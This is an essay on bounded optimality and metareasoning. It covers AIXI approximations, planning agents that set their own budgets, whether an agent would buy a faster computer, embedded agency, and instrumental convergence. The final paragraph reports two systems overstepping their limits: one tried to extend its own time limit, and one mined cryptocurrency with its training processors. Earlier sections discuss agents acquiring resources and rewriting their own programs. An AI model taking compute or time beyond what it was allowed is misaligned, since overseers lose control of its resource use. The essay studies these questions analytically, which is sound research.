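Russell and Subramanian suspect that a program which would eventually find the ideal action is a poor starting point for designing a bounded-optimal one, though they say they haven't proved it. AIXItl is consistent with their suspicion, since it preserves a form of AIXI's optimality but needs an enormous k. MC-AIXI is some evidence against it, because it started from the same ideal and became usable. However, nobody has shown that MC-AIXI is close to the best program for its machine.

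### Agents that set their own budget

Several recent agents choose part of their computing budget themselves. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, trained agents on games where time passes while the agent plans. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the agent chooses to plan for one to four frames, with 32 simulations per frame. While it plans, a fast network makes the moves. In Speed Hex and Speed Go, the board stays still, but planning uses up time on the agent's clock.

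A small network, the gate, chooses how long to plan. Making that choice also takes time, a regress that Muppidi and colleagues call a "paradox of planning-about-planning". They solve it by making the gate so fast that its running time is negligible. The gate did better than any fixed planning budget in all five games. The scores for Hex and Go are expected results in games between the programs.

| Game | Best fixed budget | Budget chosen by the gate |
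|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, every budget uses the same average computation per frame, so the improvement comes from choosing when to plan for longer. In Tetris, the gate reacts immediately when the board is almost empty and allows more planning when it is crowded. In Pac-Man, it reacts quickly when a ghost is near. The experimenters did not have to set a penalty for thinking, because a delay changes the game and the gate learns from the resulting score. They did choose the available budgets by hand, and the planner needs a perfect simulator of the game.

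In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an agent playing Atari games loses some reward each time it makes a decision, but it can choose to repeat an action for up to 40 frames before deciding again. It averaged 3.6 decisions per second, compared with 12 for the standard agent. When both agents made the same number of decisions in training, it scored higher on 75% of the games.

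In those experiments, Orenstein and colleagues based the penalty for computing a decision on the standard agent's average reward because this produced interesting behaviour. They expect real applications to have more natural penalties. A computer that steers a solar panel, for example, uses energy that the owner could otherwise sell. Penalties can also change during a decision. *Cognitive Friction* (2026) models agents that query outside tools and incur penalties that rise with delay and network congestion.

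Researchers have begun to apply the same theory to language models that reason at length before answering. A model that must divide a fixed amount of text among several questions should write more for those worth more points, other things being equal. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that reasoning models respond only weakly to point values.

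Agents seem to do better when they explicitly choose what work to do next. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that makes this choice as a separate part of its task. Across three leading language models and four benchmarks, the agent beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budgets. The experimenters still set the size of each budget, and the agent decided only how to use it.

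### Does the designer inherit the problem?

One objection to bounded optimality is that it defines the best program without finding it. The designer still has to search through the possible programs, which takes computation and can go on too long. The designer must therefore decide how long to search, which is the same kind of decision the agent was supposed to make, but with far more options to consider.

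Russell and Subramanian can find the best sequence of decision rules quickly, but only if they know each rule's running time and average reward, and the probability of each deadline. They show that the designer can learn some of this from experience, outside the agent. If each learned rule is within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of its reward is accurate to within 0.01, the resulting program is within 0.04 of the optimum. They expect that an agent whose program is too small to learn everything it needs would have to keep rewriting itself, and that no single design would be best.

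The objection is correct, but moving the work to the designer can still save a lot of computation. If 1,000 hours of computing during design save one second per decision, the time saved equals the time spent after 3.6 million decisions. Metareasoning also depends on a designer or a training process, which has to stop the regress by supplying a rule that the agent applies without first asking whether applying it is worthwhile. Examples of such rules are Russell and Wefald's one-step estimate and the gate of Muppidi and colleagues.

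However, a bounded-optimal agent need not reason about its limits. With a known deadline of 6 seconds, the best program for the three-rule agent runs the medium rule without checking a clock. In Speed Go, where the available time varies from game to game, the gate receives the remaining time as an input and plans less when little is left. The best program represents a limit only if doing so improves its results by more than the extra computation worsens them. Because the definition fixes the machine M, the best program for M may be unable to estimate what it would gain from a faster machine.

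## An offer of a faster computer

Suppose an agent earns an average reward of 0.6 per cycle. Someone offers it a faster computer, which would raise its average to 0.8, in exchange for a one-off deduction of 5 units of reward. The upgrade adds 0.2n over n cycles, so the agent recovers the 5 units after 25 cycles. With 100 cycles left, the agent ends up with 75 if it accepts and 60 if it declines. With 20 cycles left, the totals are 11 and 12, so the agent should decline.

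Anyone who knows the two averages can do this calculation, but AIXI and most of its approximations can't, because nothing in their formulas represents how well the agent itself will choose.

### The best policy and the agent's own policy

Veness and colleagues define two kinds of value after a history h. One is v(π, h), the expected total reward, up to the horizon, of an agent that follows a particular policy π. The other is V(h), the highest expected total that any policy could reach:

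V(h) = max v(π, h), over every policy π

A faster computer changes the agent's policy from π_old to π_new. With 100 cycles left, the change is worth v(π_new, h) − v(π_old, h) = 80 − 60 = 20, or 15 after the price of 5. But expectimax calculates V(h), which depends on neither policy. If a perfect player could earn 0.9 per cycle, AIXI's formula gives declining a value of 90 and buying a value of 90 − 5 = 85, so AIXI would decline, as it would even at a price of 0.01.

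The environment models don't depend on how the agent chooses its actions. A chess opponent replies to a move the same way whether a fast or a slow computer chose it. Buying the faster computer therefore changes none of the later probabilities in these models.

AIXI is right to decline a faster computer, since it already finds the best action in every cycle. MC-AIXI also declines, but mistakenly, because it plays better with more simulations in problems such as Extended Tiger. Its simulated futures leave out its computing budget, so they look the same whether or not it buys the computer. The random actions in its rollouts lower its value estimates for buying and declining by about the same amount.

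In AIXItl, each candidate program outputs a value for itself, not for the best possible program. The proofs that support these values assume that the program gets t steps in every cycle, both before and after the purchase, so AIXItl may be no better placed to judge the offer.

MC-AIXI might still come to value the upgrade by accident. Suppose each observation includes a light that is on when the new computer is running. Usually the recent actions and observations explain the higher rewards, and the light adds nothing to the prediction. But the benefits of a good decision may outlast the context, as when a robot has filled a store with food. The light then predicts rewards that the remaining context doesn't explain, and the agent would treat the new computer as a machine that dispenses reward. Even then it would have to look more than 25 cycles ahead to buy. In the 2010 experiments it looked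 at most 12 cycles ahead, over which the upgrade gains only 2.4. (None of this is an experimental result. It follows from how the agent works.)

### An agent that has seen itself play

Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions from experience, replaces V(h) with the value of the policy it expects to follow. If it has used both computers, it can learn that it chooses better with the new one. With 100 cycles left, it would then value buying at 75 and declining at 60, but with 20 left it would decline. This too is an inference, since Catt and co-authors did not study upgrades. Their definition puts no limit on Self-AIXI's computation, so only an approximation running on a real machine would gain from a faster computer.

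The agent also has to try the new computer before it can learn how the computer affects its choices. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives a similar example of an excellent swimmer who wants to reach another island. The swimmer isn't certain it would swim after jumping in, because it could also let itself sink, so it stays on the shore and never finds out. The original optimality proof for Self-AIXI rules out such cases with a technical assumption about actions the agent doesn't take. Wyeth objects that this assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion.

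The random exploration that Kim and Lee add to Self-AIXI would eventually lead the agent to buy the faster computer, but slowly. If the agent acts randomly in 0.1% of cycles and buying is one of ten possible actions, it buys by chance about once in 10,000 cycles, and pays 5 each time.

An agent could lose less reward by watching others use the computer than by trying it itself, at least if it is one of the agents of Meulemans and colleagues, which predict actions and percepts jointly. Worlds that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions, so the prior favors them, and the agent expects similar agents to behave alike. If several copies of the agent had bought the computer and then earned 0.8, this should be evidence of what the agent would do with it. Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent, so it can't use this evidence in the same way.

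### A computer the agent can consult

The offer is different if the new computer is a separate machine in the world and the agent only reads its display. AIXI learns nothing about mathematics from such a machine, since it already has the consequences of every hypothesis. It may learn other things, such as whether the machine is broken or which program someone has loaded. Wyeth concludes that AIXI has no use for calculators or scratchpads, and credits the researcher Abram Demski with the point. Wyeth had first tried to design an AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a limited reasoner, but decided that AIXI's vast computing power left little of interest to study in that setup.

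MC-AIXI, however, can learn to consult the machine. Suppose the agent is again offered the bet that a far-off digit of π is not 7, but a calculator will now display the digit first for a fee of 0.02. MC-AIXI has no built-in knowledge of calculators, but after enough rounds its context trees record that the bet loses when the display shows a 7 and wins otherwise. Consulting the calculator first is then worth 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93, compared with 0.9 for betting blindly. A horizon of two cycles is enough for MC-AIXI to make this comparison.

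The same agent would therefore pay to use someone else's processor but refuse an identical one as an upgrade to its own. Its model includes the outside processor as a source of observations but has no variable for the processor the agent runs on.

AIXI would also buy computers for some purposes. It could rent them out, or use one to run a factory that its actions can't reach. The program running the factory is part of the environment, so AIXI can predict how much more the factory would produce with faster hardware. It is indifferent only to the speed of the computer supposed to do its own thinking.

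### Heat, radiation and a suspicious trading partner

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI, which has a dualistic model, to a person playing a video game who doesn't expect the game to alter them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) instead describes an agent that is smaller than its environment and made of the same kind of parts. Such an agent can improve itself because it has parts to improve, and its environment may be large enough to contain copies of it.

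Nate Soares, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that the video-game picture makes AIXI fail in a physical body. One of Soares's examples, which Wyeth discusses, is the Heating Up game. A box holds ten prizes. The agent may take one, or it can crack the box open and take all ten, which requires a very long calculation. The box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. A sensible agent takes one prize without starting the calculation, whereas AIXItl always runs all its candidate programs, whatever the temperature.

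Wyeth doesn't find the example convincing. If an approximation of AIXI controls which calculations run on its hardware, it will learn that some of them are followed by heat, as it learns any other regularity. If it has no such control, the game punishes it for something it can't change, though it could still learn to predict the heat.

This reply works for agents that choose their calculations, such as those that set their own planning budget. AIXItl and MC-AIXI do not choose theirs, so only the complaint about fairness applies to them. Anyone who makes that complaint concedes to Soares that a better-designed agent on the same hardware would keep the prize.

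Wyeth proposes a harder version in which overheating makes the agent take actions it did not intend. In a similar example by Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory. An AIXI-like robot would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. It has seen itself misbehave there, but it never uses its past actions to predict its future ones.

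Another game requires the agent to change its own program. A robot running AIXItl carries goods worth $1, and a second robot would exchange them for goods worth $100. The second robot can't simulate anything as large as AIXItl, so it inspects a few of the first robot's memory registers and trades only if they hold a short program that is certain to hand over the goods. A very simple program written for this game gets the trade every time, but AIXItl never does, however long it trains, because it controls only its one output register.

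One could connect AIXItl's output to the registers that hold its program, but it would then probably overwrite itself with something useless while experimenting. Even if it didn't, the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply, because they assume that the same program runs in every cycle.

It works better to keep a backup copy of AIXItl elsewhere. AIXItl outputs a complete program, the robot runs it to the end, and then the robot restores AIXItl from the backup. AIXItl remains as Hutter defined it, because writing a program is just one of its possible actions. This robot can win the $100. But AIXItl's models include no connection between the backup and its later decisions, so AIXItl has no reason to protect the backup from damage.

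AIXI can be defended more generally because its mixture already includes worlds in which its output stops having any effect and another program takes over the robot, so it could plan for its replacement as it plans for any other event. To do so, it would need to give such a world a high weight before the first replacement, when no percept has yet favored that world over the alternatives. A mistake at that point may be permanent. The replacement must also be computable, so it can't be AIXI itself.

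People can't rewrite their brains to satisfy a suspicious trading partner, so the game is a harsh test of intelligence. It still counts against the claim that AIXItl is the best agent for a given physical machine.

The backup design shows why access to hardware isn't enough to solve the upgrade problem. A designer could give AIXItl an action that installs a new processor, and AIXItl could learn all of the action's effects on the world. But its candidate programs would still get the same t steps per cycle afterwards.

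### Agents computed by their world

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, instead changed the definition of the agent in three stages, starting from bounded optimality.

In the first stage, the agent's program has a fixed number of steps per cycle and a fixed amount of memory. In each cycle it outputs both an action and the program that will run in the next cycle, so it can rewrite itself. In the second stage, the environment can also read and change the agent's program and memory. Such an agent can in principle predict that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code. AIXI and AIXItl cannot predict this. But for any agent there is now an environment that recognises its program and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent a reward of 1. No agent can therefore do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run.

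In the last stage the environment computes the agent. Write πₜ for the bits that make up the agent at time t, and ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) for the probability that the environment turns the earlier versions into this one. The value of a history of versions is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], over every possible πₜ

where u is the utility and γₜ is the weight given to time t. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value among all programs up to a chosen length. There are no separate actions and percepts, and no maximum over later choices. There is also no time limit, because the physics of the environment determines how many steps the agent gets.

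This definition gives the faster computer the correct value. If one initial program buys it and another declines, the first goes on to earn 0.8 per cycle under ρ and the second 0.6, because ρ describes what the two machines will do. With equal weights for all times, the values over 100 cycles are 75 and 60. Orseau and Ring point out that such an agent can improve the physical device it runs on, and that AIXI and AIXItl can neither predict nor control such effects.

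The agent need not understand any of this. Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed local rules. One pattern of cells is the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 for as long as this pattern survives. The best initial program is the one whose heart survives longest on average. The program need not contain this goal, and the agent may or may not reason about its own calculations, depending on which works better. Orseau and Ring conclude that only whoever picks the initial program makes a genuine choice, and those programmers are part of the environment too.

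The weak point is ρ, because someone has to know how the world turns each version of the agent into the next. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into this. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the framework has no equation for calculating ρ, because it makes no assumption about what the agent observes. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture every problem of embedded agents, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. The definition therefore gives the right answer about the upgrade only if someone has already put the 0.6 and the 0.8 into ρ.

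An agent that sees its later versions as ordinary parts of the world also faces logical problems. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarises work by Benja Fallenstein and Soares on agents that reason about their successors by formal proof. A naively designed agent of this kind can put off an important task forever. Suppose it has to press a button once, on any day. Each day it proves that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job until then, and tomorrow's version reasons in the same way. A faster successor would not help, because each version's reasoning is valid by the rules it uses.

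In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) also treat the agent as part of its environment's computation, but they ask how it should learn when its capacity is limited. Their agent occupies a finite region of an unlimited environment such as Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton that can carry out any computation. The agent has an input area, an output area and an internal state whose size limits its memory and computation. However large the region, the environment has greater capacity.

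These agents seek "interactivity" instead of reward. Roughly, an agent scores highly if its future behavior is complex but predictable from its past experience. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its score, and that an agent that stops learning is no longer optimal. In their experiments, deep linear networks reached higher interactivity as they grew, while ordinary deep networks had trouble sustaining it. So more capacity is valuable in this theory, at least for agents that can use it. But the goal was chosen to make continual learning worthwhile, so the result doesn't show that an agent with some other goal would want a larger region.

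### Reflective oracles

A different line of research keeps AIXI's planning and widens its set of hypotheses to include ones that contain agents like AIXI itself. Making the agent computable isn't enough to achieve this, because a program inside the environment could then predict what the agent expects and do the opposite.

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether a given program prints 1 with a probability greater than p. The programs can also query the oracle, even about themselves. For example, a program might query whether it will print 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers yes or no at random, with equal chances. The program then prints 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the definition allows either answer when the probability equals the threshold.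 MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* describes how agents with such an oracle can treat other agents as ordinary parts of the environment. When these agents play against each other, they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* uses reflective oracles to build a set of strategies that includes all the computable ones and the best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the set. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that this gives reflective AIXI, which uses such an oracle, a better computability result than anyone has proved for AIXI itself.

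They also say that reflective AIXI is still computationally unbounded, which they call a serious limitation, and that it is unclear how the agent would treat its own improvement. In the upgrade problem, it would have no more reason than AIXI to buy the faster computer. Its hypotheses can include agents as capable as itself, but its planning still assumes that it will always choose the best action.

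Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, drops that assumption. It uses a reflective oracle to predict actions and percepts together, and plans only one step ahead. This lets it learn that its hardware makes mistakes. Suppose a right action earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and a faulty chip turns 40% of right actions into wrong ones before the agent records them. AIXI's history then contains many wrong actions with poor results, and AIXI plans to take only right ones from now on. Self-reflective AIXI can learn that it will keep earning an average of 0.6 per cycle. If a new chip makes mistakes only 20% of the time, self-reflective AIXI has a reason to give up 5 units of reward for the chip when more than 25 cycles remain, provided that it has some evidence of how it behaves with the new chip.

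This upgrade improves reliability, though, and the agent still needs unlimited computation to make its predictions. The theory is also unfinished. Wyeth had a theorem that the agent is nearly optimal if it sufficiently trusts itself to keep choosing well, but has since marked it as broken. The agent may underestimate the value of actions it never takes, as the swimmer on the shore does.

### Do most goals favor more computing power?

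The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to improve themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers take care to prevent it. A chess program and a program that designs medicines could both benefit from a second data centre. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, that some means are useful for almost any end. He includes better thinking and more resources among these means, and more computing power helps with both.

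Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave the argument a mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Their model divides the universe into separate regions. Actions in a region can use up resources or produce them, and the agent can use only the resources it has. Suppose the agent's goal doesn't depend on what happens in one region. If the agent can extract more resources from that region than it uses there, and has a use for the surplus elsewhere, leaving the region alone is not optimal. For example, a chess program whose goal doesn't depend on a forest could still use the electricity from burning it.

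This model explains why an agent would want resources for acting on the world, but not why it would want them for thinking, because the agent in the model, like AIXI, follows the best feasible strategy however hard that strategy is to find. The argument for faster thinking applies to agents whose choices are worse than the best available. Even such an agent acts on the incentive only if it can estimate the improvement, or if training or a designer has given it a habit of acquiring hardware.

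Bostrom allowed for exceptions. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own, and if knowledge or processing is expensive, an agent may prefer less of it. If the upgrade in the original offer had a price of 25 instead of 5, it would not be worth buying even with 100 cycles left. An agent that discounts the future by a constant factor γ per cycle gains 0.2/(1 − γ) in total, which is more than the original price of 5 only if γ is above 0.96.

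A goal that the agent can fully achieve also weakens the incentive, though it may not remove it. Suppose that each cycle gives a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent only wants a total of at least 50 after 100 cycles. With the old computer it succeeds about 98% of the time. With the new one it needs 55, because 5 are deducted for the computer, but it is almost certain to get them. An agent that maximises its chance of success would therefore still buy the computer. Bostrom makes the same point about a machine told to make a fixed number of paperclips, which could keep using resources to check its count. An agent that is content with a 95% chance of success has no such reason to buy, because the old computer already gives it a better chance than that.

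Other critics doubt the thesis itself. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to argue that rational agents with randomly selected desires would tend to choose options that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more choices later. He finds no general tendency to acquire resources or improve themselves. This is a good reason not to treat the thesis as a law for every goal and situation. It is weaker evidence about faster computers, because standard decision theory assumes an agent that already chooses perfectly and so gains nothing from thinking faster. For agents that make mistakes, the case for buying a faster computer depends less on their desires than on the price, the time left and how much better they would choose with it.

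In a few documented cases, AI systems have taken or tried to take more time or computing power than their designers intended. In 2024 Sakana AI reported that The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments, had tried to extend a time limit when its experiments took too long, instead of making them faster. *Let It Flow*, a technical report by Alibaba researchers from the end of 2025, describes an agent called ROME that used processors to mine cryptocurrency during its training, although nobody had asked it to. Instrumental convergence would lead one to expect both actions, but neither case establishes a motive. A longer time limit would let an experiment finish, which was the task, and mining uses up processors without improving the agent's decisions. Better evidence would come from offering a system extra computing power at different prices, in some tasks where it helps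 and others where it doesn't, and seeing whether the system accepts mainly when the extra power is worth the price.
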